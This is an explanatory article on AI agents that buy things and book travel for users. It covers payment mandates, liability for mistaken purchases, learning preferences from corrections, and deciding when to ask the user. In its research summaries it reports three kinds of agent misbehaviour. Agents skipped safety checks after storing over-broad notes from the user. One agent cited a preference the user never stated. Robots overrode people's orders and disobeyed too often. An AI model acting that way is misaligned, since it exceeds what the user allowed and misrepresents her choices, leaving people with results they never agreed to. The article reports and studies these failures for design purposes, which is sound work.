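3. The merchant's software checks the basket against the constraints that apply to it, while the payment companies check the payment. If any check fails, the purchase does not go ahead.

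AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent from presenting another mandate before it receives a rejection of the previous one, which prevents duplicate purchases.

These checks can enforce only what the user has stated in a form that software can test. Suppose a traveller signs a mandate for a flight to Lisbon on Friday for no more than 250 euros. A 190-euro flight with an overnight wait between terminals passes every check. She could have set a maximum connection time if she had thought of it and the system supported one, but not if she had yet to form that preference. Advance mandates therefore suit routine purchases whose conditions people know beforehand, such as buying a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

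The first version of AP2 described a way to switch from a mandate to a specific choice by the user. For example, a user asks for two concert tickets near the stage for up to $1,000. The merchant has three kinds of seat that qualify and asks the agent to bring the user back to pick one. Or it may sell the cheapest qualifying tickets without asking. The merchant decides by weighing the risk of losing the sale against the risk of a dissatisfied customer, so the user cannot count on seeing the options.

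Approving a basket helps the user only if she reads what she signs. In another example from the first version, the agent picks blue shoes instead of red ones and the user approves the basket without noticing. Her signature is then evidence that she accepted the blue shoes. If the agent had instead bought them under a mandate that specified red, comparing the mandate with the order would have supported her claim. She gives up that protection by approving the basket.

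### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Signed records can show what a user approved, but Luitel points out that AP2 does not determine who bears the loss. In the United States, that depends partly on the payment method.

Regulation E contains the main rules for consumers' debit card payments and bank transfers. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, CFPB (2016), someone who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than the owner allowed, unless the owner has notified the bank. Goodwin applies the same principle to AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes that US law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transactions, typically to $50 on a credit card, but that limit offers little protection if the law treats the agent's purchase as authorised.

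A user who paid by credit card can also dispute the charge under Regulation Z if she did not accept the goods or services or the merchant did not deliver them as agreed. If she succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin expects some customers to claim a delivery problem when they merely dislike their agent's choice. A traveller unhappy with an overnight connection would have a weak case, since the airline is offering the flight it sold.

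Some companies have set their own rules on who pays for an AI agent's mistaken purchases. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that the retailer changed its terms in March to treat every order by its assistant as authorised by the customer, even a mistaken one. According to Kiplinger, American Express was the only credit card provider that protected customers against incorrect AI purchases in November 2026. Merchants may also give refunds they do not owe. Fortune (2026) quotes a man who said he would expect a refund from the Gap if his agent bought a blazer there by mistake, whatever the terms said.

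The British rules also favour credit cards. Coyle (2026) explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that consumers are normally bound once they authenticate a payment, even if an AI system chose the goods. Credit card issuers commonly suspend a disputed charge while they investigate, but someone who paid by debit card or transfer has already lost the money and must try to recover it. New EU rules extend strict product liability to software but do not cover purely financial losses, such as the price of an unwanted ticket.

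Whether a user can recover the money from the agent's provider is mostly unsettled. Goodwin expects disputes over "the details that the parties are silent about", and expects courts to decide them case by case. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule would cover the shirt that the user said not to buy, but it would not clearly cover a preference that the user never mentioned. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents to keep records of what they do for users, but according to Luitel, it would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the merchant's order and the payment.

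Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm most easily. By that test, a traveller who dislikes a particular airport might bear the loss if the agent asked and she didn't mention it, since doing so would have taken a few seconds. The agent's provider would pay for the impossible customs connection, because software can look up a transfer rule more easily than a passenger can guess that it exists. The provider would probably also pay for the night between terminals if the ticket was nonrefundable and the agent bought it without showing her the itinerary.

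## What an agent learns from a correction

A traveller who objects to a flight has spent time noticing the problem and explaining it. If the agent makes the same mistake on her next trip, that effort has improved only one itinerary. A correction is worth the effort only if it prevents later errors, so the agent has to work out which later trips it applies to.

### How far a correction reaches

Suppose the traveller rejects a draft with the words "not through that airport". She may mean only this trip, because her father is coming and the walk between gates is long. She may want to avoid the airport in winter, when snow closes it, or on every trip. Or she may have nothing against the airport and object to the nine-hour wait there. A short connection somewhere else would satisfy her in all four cases, so the current booking gives the agent no way to tell them apart. Later trips do:

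| What she meant | Two hours there in January | Two hours there in July | Nine hours at another airport in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on this trip | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Not in winter | Avoid | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Never | Avoid | Avoid | Acceptable |
| No long connections | Acceptable | Acceptable | Avoid |

An agent that reads a correction too narrowly will repeat the mistake, and the user will have to object again, which at least gives the agent another clue. Reading a correction too broadly is harder to notice. If the agent wrongly decides that a user never wants to fly through a certain airport, it stops showing her those flights. She may pay more for other routes for years without seeing the flight that would have prompted her to correct the agent.

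Coactive learning, described earlier, stores what it learns as numerical weights. Agents built on language models usually write lessons in words instead, and the wording determines how broadly each lesson applies.

### An agent that asks and also learns from corrections

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested whether an agent can keep up with users whose preferences change. Their method, PAHF, runs in a loop:

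1. The agent searches its notes about the user. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks a question and stores the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it, and the agent updates its notes.

In the paper's example, Kate tells the agent that she wants a Coke. The next day the agent brings Coke again, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day the agent brings tea, but by then she has switched to coffee. Her first correction adds an exception to her preference for Coke. Her second reports preference drift, a change in what the user wants after the agent has recorded it. An agent that mistakes an exception for a change will discard a recorded preference that still holds.

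The memory is a deliberately simple set of short, plain-language notes, kept separately for each user. The agent retrieves the few notes whose meaning is closest to the current request. After a user responds, a language model checks the response for anything personal and summarises what it finds, skipping replies such as "thank you". The model merges the summary into an existing note if one is similar enough, and otherwise adds it as a new note.

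The tests covered household tasks for a robot, such as fetching a drink, and online shopping, where the agent chose one of three products or bought nothing. The household tests had 40 simulated users with 30 tasks each per phase, and the shopping tests had 20 with 45 tasks each. GPT-4o played the agent and the users, except that a fixed program checked the purchases and reported which feature was wrong.

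Each test had four phases. In phase 1, the agent started with an empty memory and learned from feedback. Phase 2 tested it on new tasks without feedback. Then the users' preferences changed. In the household tasks their rules reversed, so that someone who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. In shopping, the preferred features were reshuffled at random. The agent repeated the phase 1 tasks with feedback in phase 3, and phase 4 tested it again without feedback. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents got right in the two test phases:

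| Agent | Household, phase 2 | Household, phase 4 | Shopping, phase 2 | Shopping, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Only asks | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Only learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions fell from 54.1 to 35.7 percent after the change. Its outdated notes made it perform worse than the agent with no memory. The agent that only learned from corrections stayed at about 68 percent, and adding questions improved on that by only half a point in phase 4, which is within the margin of error. Questions helped most at the start of phase 1, when an agent without them had to guess and rely on the user to correct the result.

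Shopping does not show the same collapse. The agent that only asked improved from 34.4 to 56.0 percent, although it finished 11 to 14 points behind the agents that learned from corrections. One possible reason is that a random reshuffle, unlike a reversal, leaves some old notes correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because every agent with a memory did much better in phase 4. The later shopping tasks may have been easier for an agent with notes.

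### Why a confident memory stops an agent asking

In one published exchange from the household tasks, the agent made a mistake because Avery's favourite drink had changed from herbal tea to coffee. When asked for "my favourite drink", the agent found its note about herbal tea, concluded that the request was clear and fetched the tea. It asked questions only when it was unsure, and the outdated note had made it sure. According to Liang and colleagues, this agent rarely asked anything in phase 3, even though it was consistently wrong. A correction avoids this problem because the user starts it, however sure the agent is.

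The result depends partly on the agent's instructions, which were to ask when its memory held nothing relevant. One of the worked examples also showed an agent acting on a stored preference without checking. A designer could instead have the agent date its notes and occasionally ask, "Still herbal tea?" The experiment did not include such an agent, so although it shows that asking only when in doubt fails after a preference changes, occasional questions might still detect the change.

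### How many mistakes the agent should make

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose a user delegates *T* tasks and her preferences change at most *K* times. A share γ of the tasks is ambiguous, and on each of those the agent asks *k* questions with *m* possible answers. Then:

Expected mistakes = O(*K* + γ*T* / *m*ᵏ)

The O means the number of mistakes grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor. The first term counts one mistake per change of preference, after which the user's correction teaches the agent the new preference. The second counts ambiguous tasks on which the agent still chooses wrongly after asking questions. For 100 bookings, 30 of them ambiguous, with two changes of preference and two four-way questions per ambiguous booking, the expression comes to 2 + 30/16, or about four mistakes.

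Without corrections, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T*, even if no task is ambiguous. In the proof, a preference changes once, at a random moment, and the agent gets no sign of it. The agent does best by switching halfway through, but it still averages 25 mistakes over 100 trips. Without questions, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to γ*T*, because the agent has to guess on every ambiguous task.

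These limits rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent can always find a question that divides the remaining possibilities evenly, so that any answer cuts the chance of a wrong action to at most 1/*m* of what it was. The second is that users always answer correctly, but in the product-search study by Zou and colleagues, 12 to 17 percent of answers were wrong.

The other assumption is that users report every error, and that each report tells the agent what to do on later tasks until the next change. But a traveller who never notices that a cheaper flight existed won't report the error. And a correction like "Not through that airport" tells the agent what to change in this booking, but fits four possible rules for the next one. If the agent has to make a separate mistake to rule out each wrong rule, one change of preference can require several corrections.

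### Learning from edits

People also correct an agent by rewriting part of its draft without explaining why. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a method that turns such edits into written preferences. This is the method that CLIPR outperformed in the kitchen study. When the user edits a draft substantially, a language model compares the two versions and describes a preference that would explain the difference, such as "bullet points". CIPHER stores this description with a representation of the document. When it drafts the next document, it retrieves the preferences it inferred from the most similar earlier ones and follows them.

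GPT-4 played both the writer and the user over 200 documents per task. The user's preferences depended on the type of document. For example, emails to friends were supposed to be informal, and emails to superiors structured. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. Two other methods applied a single inferred preference to all documents, including those it didn't fit, and on summaries they increased editing by 20 and 35 percent over the agent that learned nothing.

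One edit can have many explanations, so later methods tested each explanation before relying on it. PREDICT (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) writes a new text from the inferred preference and revises the preference if the text differs from the user's own version. It then splits the preference into parts, such as "use emojis", and scores each part against several of the user's texts, from −2 for a strong contradiction to +2 for strong confirmation. It drops any part with an average score below 0.25. On a scale where 0 is writing without any preferences and 100 is writing with the true ones, PREDICT scored 41 points higher than CIPHER. The check against several texts contributed only 2 to 5 of those points.

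*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that PROSE, a successor to CIPHER, beat it by 33 percent in tests with four language models. But written preferences are not always the best form of memory, since giving the model the user's earlier texts as examples worked as well as PREDICT for emails and better for summaries. Combining examples with inferred preferences worked best.

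The users in the experiments above were all language models. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two simplified methods on 30 people, who edited summaries for children or for busy managers. Both methods produced better drafts after a single edit when the users were simulated. With people, giving the model earlier edits as examples brought no significant improvement. Keeping a list of inferred preferences did bring a significant improvement, but only eight people used that version, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. The paper concluded that neither method was worth the extra computation.

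One problem was that the inferred preferences were too vague to act on. In one case the model correctly noted that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it didn't specify a target length, so later summaries were no shorter. People's edits were also less thorough and less consistent than the simulated ones, which made them harder to learn from. The sample was small, and a current model might do better than GPT-4o. Still, the 31 and 73 percent savings measured with simulated users may not carry over to real users.

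### Silence as evidence

When a user leaves a draft almost untouched, CIPHER treats the preference behind it as confirmed. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the user was to object. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a traveller dislikes an airport, books a connection there and hears no complaint. If she complains about 60 percent of the connections she dislikes and none of the others, the chance that she dislikes this one falls to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29 percent. If she complains about only 10 percent of those she dislikes, it falls only to 47 percent. After three trips without a complaint, the chances are 6 and 42 percent respectively, so the agent learns little even from a long silence if the user seldom complains.

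In Gröner and Chiou's study of human editors, an unchanged summary could mean that it was good or that the participant was making little effort. They excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, taking this as a sign of low effort. An agent cannot exclude its users, many of whom will be busy. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues add that whether someone edits a draft does not show if it meets 65 percent of their preferences or all of them.

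Someone who fixes the greeting of an email and sends it has not necessarily approved the rest. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) simulated "strong" users, who corrected everything they disliked, and "weak" users, who corrected only some of it each time. Training a model to imitate the strong users' edited summaries reduced the average editing cost from 0.95 to 0.54. With the weak users' edits, the cost was still 0.93, because the model had learned to copy the faults those users left in.

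An edited text is better evidence that the user prefers it to the draft than that it is what the user wants. When Misra and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of evidence together, the cost fell to 0.21 with strong users' edits and 0.36 with weak users' edits. With weak users' edits to emails, however, the combined training was barely better than no training.

An agent can mistake its own suggestion for the user's choice. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an agent suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user changed the subject and asked when her passport expired. The memory software recorded that she preferred author-narrated audiobooks and had chosen one. The agent later justified a decision by citing this preference, which she had never expressed.

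### Lessons that are too broad

Even when the user says what she wants, the agent may store more than she said. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark that audits agents' memories, has a separate label for one-off requirements recorded as standing preferences. In its example, a user asks once for code in ANSI C, an old standard of C, and the agent then records that the user prefers C examples in that form.

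Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, measured how often agents record a user's instruction too broadly and what that leads to. Their agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. Of 599 such notes, 93 percent were broader than the user's instruction.

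The researchers then gave the agents new, high-stakes tasks in which a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1 percent of the time. With notes from the chores, Sonnet skipped it 66 to 81 percent of the time and Opus 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding, though all the notes came from coding. The scenarios were designed to expose the failure, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

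Better notes would solve only part of the problem, because the agents still skipped the check in 10 to 60 percent of cases when they received the original conversation instead of a note. They had an accurate record of a request about a minor chore but applied the request to something else. An agent with a perfect transcript of the traveller's complaint about one airport in January could likewise apply it to other airports or other months.

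Agents can also wrongly apply a preference from one part of a person's life to another. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, a user asked the assistant in a personal session to take one task at a time. The assistant saved this as a general rule and recorded a later correction from work as a narrow exception. With three of the four models tested, it then applied the personal rule at work. Across the benchmark, agents that kept their memory in a file carried a preference from one context into the other in 26.9 percent of the pairs tested. The file did help them keep up with preferences that changed over time, so an agent can track such changes well and still misjudge where a preference applies.

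An agent can record that a preference has changed and still be influenced by the old one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who asks for material on Indian classical music theory. The agent recommends suitable material but ties it to the user's former interest in the Pacific Islands.

### Keeping a lesson within its scope

One remedy is to store the circumstances along with the correction. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps with planning and emails, describes each change to a plan and the stage of the work at which the user made it. It learns from edits to an email's format and style but ignores edits to content, such as a specific date. A travel agent could likewise record "rejected a nine-hour January connection at this airport, travelling with her father" instead of "dislikes this airport". With the longer note, the agent can keep considering all four readings until a later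 trip helps to distinguish them.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that turns corrections into rules for coding and other agents. The system decides whether a correction should apply after the current task and records the conditions and exceptions. It does not store instructions meant for one task, and it does not activate a rule when a correction's scope is unclear. Later feedback can revise a rule, but the system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. The user's latest instruction always takes precedence.

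Zhou and colleagues also found that agents often fail to follow corrections they have stored. They took 29 preferences from real users' corrections of coding agents and tested whether six models followed them in new tasks. The models did so 32 percent of the time with no memory, 43 percent with Mem0, a widely used memory system, and 55 percent when given all the rules. Specifying when each rule applied and checking the agent's work together raised this to 70 percent.

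On travel-planning tasks with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 56 percent of the applicable preferences without memory and 13 percent with TellOnce. The best competing method was close behind with that model, at 16 percent, but TellOnce had a clear lead with two weaker models. Because TellOnce is cautious, a user may have to repeat an unclear correction.

Designers can also let users read and edit what the agent has stored. Gao and colleagues count this as an advantage of keeping preferences in plain language. The audiobook listener could then delete a choice she never made. But the user has to find the error, and one as small as the "after lunch" rule in the kitchen study is easy to miss. In *The Memory Trap*, the breadth of a note's wording did not reliably predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so a user could approve a reasonable-looking note and still get a bad result. It would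 help if the agent also showed the note's effect, for example, "Because of this rule, I left out 14 flights."

The most direct remedy is to ask the user about scope, for example, "Should I avoid that airport on every trip, only in winter, or just this time?" This suits a traveller who already knows the answer. Someone who has just discovered that she dislikes the connection may never have considered whether she would mind it in July, and a hasty "every trip" would give the agent a rule she doesn't hold. The agent can apply the correction to the current booking, keep the details, and wait to ask about scope until it matters. If a July flight through the same airport would save her 120 euros, the agent can show it beside the alternative and ask whether her objection still applies.

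## Choosing between asking, showing, acting and inferring by expected cost

Answering a question takes a traveller a few seconds, while an unwanted nonrefundable ticket may cost her hundreds of dollars. An agent could therefore estimate how much time and money she would lose on average if it asked, showed a draft or booked without checking, and pick the option with the smallest loss. If this works, people who favour asking and people who favour showing may each be right for some bookings.

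### The expected cost of each choice

Suppose an agent has found a flight that fits everything the traveller has said. The calculation needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the flight breaks a constraint she has not mentioned.
- *L* is her loss if it does, after any refund.
- *c* and *d* are what a question and a draft cost her in time and annoyance.
- *q* and *s* are the chances that a question and a draft reveal the constraint, if there is one.

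If the agent learns of the constraint in time, assume that it can find another flight at no extra cost. The expected costs are then:

- **Act:** *pL*
- **Ask:** *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*
- **Show:** *d* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*

The figures in the next table are invented. The chance of a broken constraint is 20 percent. A question costs $2, and a draft costs $4 and reveals the constraint 85 percent of the time. A question reveals an unspoken preference 90 percent of the time but a triggered one only 30 percent.

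| Missing preference | Loss | Act | Ask | Show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered (he would mind a night between terminals, but only on seeing it) | $300 | $60.00 | $44.00 | **$13.00** |
| Unspoken (she has sworn never to use that airport again) | $300 | $60.00 | **$8.00** | $13.00 |
| Triggered | $20 | **$4.00** | $4.80 | $4.60 |

Each choice has the lowest expected cost in one case. A loss of $20 might represent the trouble of cancelling a refundable ticket, which is too small to justify taking up the traveller's time with a question or a draft.

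The same comparison works as a rule about the value of information. In the first row, a draft costs $4 and prevents an expected loss of *psL*, or $51, while a question costs $2 and prevents *pqL*, or $18. The agent should consult the user only if some step prevents more loss than it costs, and should then choose the step with the largest difference. In the last row, a draft costs $4 and prevents only $3.40, so it isn't worth showing.

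An agent often can't tell whether a missing preference is unspoken or triggered. With a $300 loss, a draft has the lower expected cost on these figures unless the agent is more than about 86 percent sure that the preference is unspoken.

The agent can also ask first and then show a draft. For the unspoken preference with a $300 loss, this costs $6.90 instead of $8 if the draft catches 85 percent of what the question missed. The 85 percent figure may be too optimistic, because a traveller who has never heard of transit visas could overlook the problem both times. The draft repays its cost only if it catches more than two-thirds of what the question missed.

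### What a good default changes

An agent that infers what the user wants still has to act, ask or show. A good default lowers *p*, the chance of a broken constraint. If it halves *p* to 10 percent and the loss is $300, the cost of acting falls from $60 to $30, and the cost of showing a draft falls from $13 to $8.50. Showing is still the best choice for a triggered preference. *p* would have to fall below about 1.6 percent before booking without a draft became cheaper.

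When the possible loss is smaller, a good default can change the decision. If a triggered preference would lead to a $40 loss, the expected cost is $5.20 for a draft and $8 for acting. If the default halves *p*, a draft costs $4.60 and acting costs $4, so the agent should book.

### How REVOIR estimates the costs

An agent has no table in which to look up these quantities. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model estimate them during the conversation. Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game and works as follows:

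1. The model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. It drafts an answer or plan and estimates how well this would serve the user under each hypothesis. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the user's reply under each hypothesis, revises the weights, and drafts and scores a new answer. The average score, minus the cost of reading and replying, is the value of asking.
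4. If the user can correct a result, it simulates the corrections in the same way and adds their expected benefit to the value of acting.
5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

Unlike questioning by information gain, REVOIR favours the question that most improves the result, and it stops when no question improves it enough.

Step 4 can reverse the decision. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The right result is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.1. If the first result is final, acting on the more likely meaning is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the user can correct the result, acting loses 0.1 only when the first result is wrong. Acting is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, so the agent should act.

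### Fewer clarifications when the user can correct

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. A simulated user had one meaning in mind. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer was final. In the other, the user could reject it and explain what the question meant. The table counts questions and corrections together as clarifications, for the small model Llama-3.1-8B:

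| Method | Clarifications, first answer final | Clarifications, user can correct | Correctness out of 1, user can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.18 | 3.63 | 0.569 |
| REVOIR's procedure, but maximising information gain | 8.18 | 9.25 | 0.556 |
| Asking until sufficiently certain | 3.86 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Step-by-step reasoning without a calculation | 3.80 | 5.09 | 0.568 |

REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total when the user could correct it. The total fell at six of the seven tested limits on how many words the user was willing to read and write. At the strictest limit, it rose from 1.94 to 2.24 because REVOIR asked roughly one fewer question but received 1.25 corrections.

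REVOIR's answers were hardly better than those of the other methods, so its advantage here is that it saves effort. It also still performed well when the simulated user evaded a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly".

After a wrong answer in this test, the user only had to read it and write a sentence. In the example with two meanings, acting first is no longer the better choice if each wrong result also does more than 0.15 in harm, and an unwanted ticket could easily do that much.

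Acting first also relies on users to notice errors. The researchers asked people to read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. They would have accepted the other ten answers, six of which looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the user was supposed to have in mind. Real users may therefore accept some wrong answers. In the example with two meanings, acting first beats asking only if users catch more than five-sixths of errors.

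When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned briefly and answered directly, without calculating anything, it beat all the methods that asked questions. This was apparently because it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise long answers. An agent can similarly include four itineraries in a draft, but it can't buy four tickets to cover every possibility.

### Two questions instead of twenty-two

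A second test, ADAPT, is closer to delegation. An agent in a simulated kitchen has to carry out a task such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The user answers questions but offers no corrections. These are the results for people whose profiles the agents had not seen:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
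| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with other people's profiles as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Given all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

With two well-chosen questions, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that asked 22. Examples of other people's preferences added another 6.5 points, which supports the argument that inference and questions work best together.

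Comparing values explains only part of this success. How an agent represents its guesses can matter as much as the rule it applies to them. REVOIR got these scores by estimating the probability of each preference separately. When it instead weighed complete sets of preferences against one another, without examples, it satisfied only 33 to 36 percent, about the same as an agent that reasoned step by step without any calculation (36.8 percent).

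### Asking more when more is at stake

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had proposed a similar rule in January for agents whose actions are final. Their agent estimates the best result it could expect from acting now and from acting after each possible answer to a question. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement if that improvement exceeds a fixed cost, and otherwise acts.

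One example compares guessing an animal, where success earns 1 point, with diagnosing a patient, where it earns 10. Each question deducts 0.05 points in both tasks. One agent kept asking until it was 90 percent confident, regardless of how many points were at stake. It asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, although its guess was already right after eight, and it stopped after nine in the medical case and got the diagnosis wrong. Another agent, which calculated the value of information, asked eight questions about the animal and 13 about the patient, and was right both times.

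In a test on flights, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Using GPT-4.1, it asked an average of 1.5 questions and earned an average reward of 0.36. An agent that always asked four questions earned the same reward, and one that asked none earned 0.17.

Across all the tests, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each one. It did badly when questions were expensive. These scores come from the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting the cost of the questions:

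| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the best alternative was never to ask. The agent could also have chosen not to ask, so it probably overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues also found that its probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals, which is worrying because medical errors carry ten times the penalty.

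### When no option meets every condition

The cost formulas assume that an acceptable plan exists. If there is no flight to Lisbon on Friday for under $250, learning more about what the traveller likes will not produce one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, add this case to a rule that needs no probabilities:

- **Act** if some option is acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be.
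- **Ask** if every possible preference has an acceptable option, but no single option suits them all.
- **Relax** a condition, at the lowest cost the user's terms allow, if no option meets all the conditions.

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a traveller cares more about price or about arriving early. If the cheapest flight also arrives earliest, the agent should book it without asking. If not, it should ask which matters more. If every flight is over budget, it should propose a change, such as spending $15 more or leaving on Saturday.

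When one option suits every possible preference, *p* is zero for that option, so acting is also the better choice under the cost formulas. When no option does, the agent must ask under Li and colleagues' rule, however little is at stake, whereas under the formulas it could book in the $20 case.

The benchmark has 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, arranged in pairs. The agent should act in one task of each pair and ask or relax a condition in the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57 percent of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.56 percent of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

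GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test. It asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was above low, and its answers were less accurate than REVOIR's. The two tests differ in many ways, so they don't show that newer models generally ask too much or too little. They do suggest that an agent should check whether the answer would matter rather than rely on its own inclination to ask.

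Li and colleagues found they could encourage that check by giving the models precise instructions, on half of the tasks, about what a response should contain. The share of GPT-6 Astra's responses that were correct in every respect rose from 50.79 to 94.40 percent, largely because it stopped leaving out required details, such as the action to take after relaxing a condition. When the instructions also required evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference, the share of pairs with both decisions right rose from 85.74 to 95.19 percent. A booking agent could write down which flight it would choose if the traveller minded the airport and which it would choose if she didn't, and ask her only if the two flights were different.

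An agent that knows it must relax a condition still has to choose which one. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested whether small language models could infer from a conversation which of a car buyer's conditions mattered least. The best method picked the right condition 56 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time with four conditions and 50 percent with two. If an agent is wrong about 44 percent of the time and a wrong choice costs $300, acting has an expected cost of $132. Showing the user the proposed change first costs about $24 with the invented figures used earlier, so the agent should do that before committing.

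### Constraints the agent never imagined

These methods can weigh only possibilities the agent has thought of. If none of REVOIR's hypotheses includes a transit visa, no simulated user will object that one is missing, and the agent will see no reason to ask about it.

Being unaware of a possibility differs from being sure that it is false. An agent that is certain the traveller needs no visa gives full weight to "she needs no visa" and none to the opposite. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2013) shows that when someone is unaware of a possibility, neither it nor its opposite carries any weight in their choices. The usual method of revising probabilities doesn't work when such a person learns of the possibility. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) discusses a patient whose doctor mentions something the patient had never considered. The patient had assigned it no probability,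 so he has nothing to revise, and Piermont proposes an extended rule for such cases.

An agent that infers a user's preferences can do worse than one that makes no inferences if its model omits a feature the user cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated robots that inferred a person's preferences from her orders and overrode orders that seemed mistaken. With an accurate model of her preferences, such a robot did better than one that always obeyed. When the model left out features she cared about, the robot was overconfident, disobeyed too often, and could do worse than the obedient one. Including irrelevant features did much less harm.

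One reply is therefore to have the agent track more features than seem necessary. Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each action itself if that order were all it knew about the person. With a suitable model it nearly always would, because some set of preferences usually makes the ordered action the best choice. If it would often have chosen differently, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and no worse when none were. An AI travel agent could let the user choose her first few flights and check whether its model can explain each choice.

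A correction can also reveal that something is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that methods which track uncertainty usually consider which hypothesis is right, without considering whether any of them is. Their robot also estimates a number, β, for how closely a person's behaviour follows each hypothesis:

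*P*(*u* | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × *C*(*u*, θ))

Here *u* is what the person does, θ is a hypothesis about her preferences, and *C* is the cost of her action if θ is true. The person nearly always chooses low-cost actions when β is high, and her actions look random when it is near zero. If a correction has a high cost under every hypothesis, only a low β can explain it, so the robot learns little from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, reports that the approach greatly reduced what the robot wrongly learned from corrections it couldn't explain, without impairing what it learned from the others.

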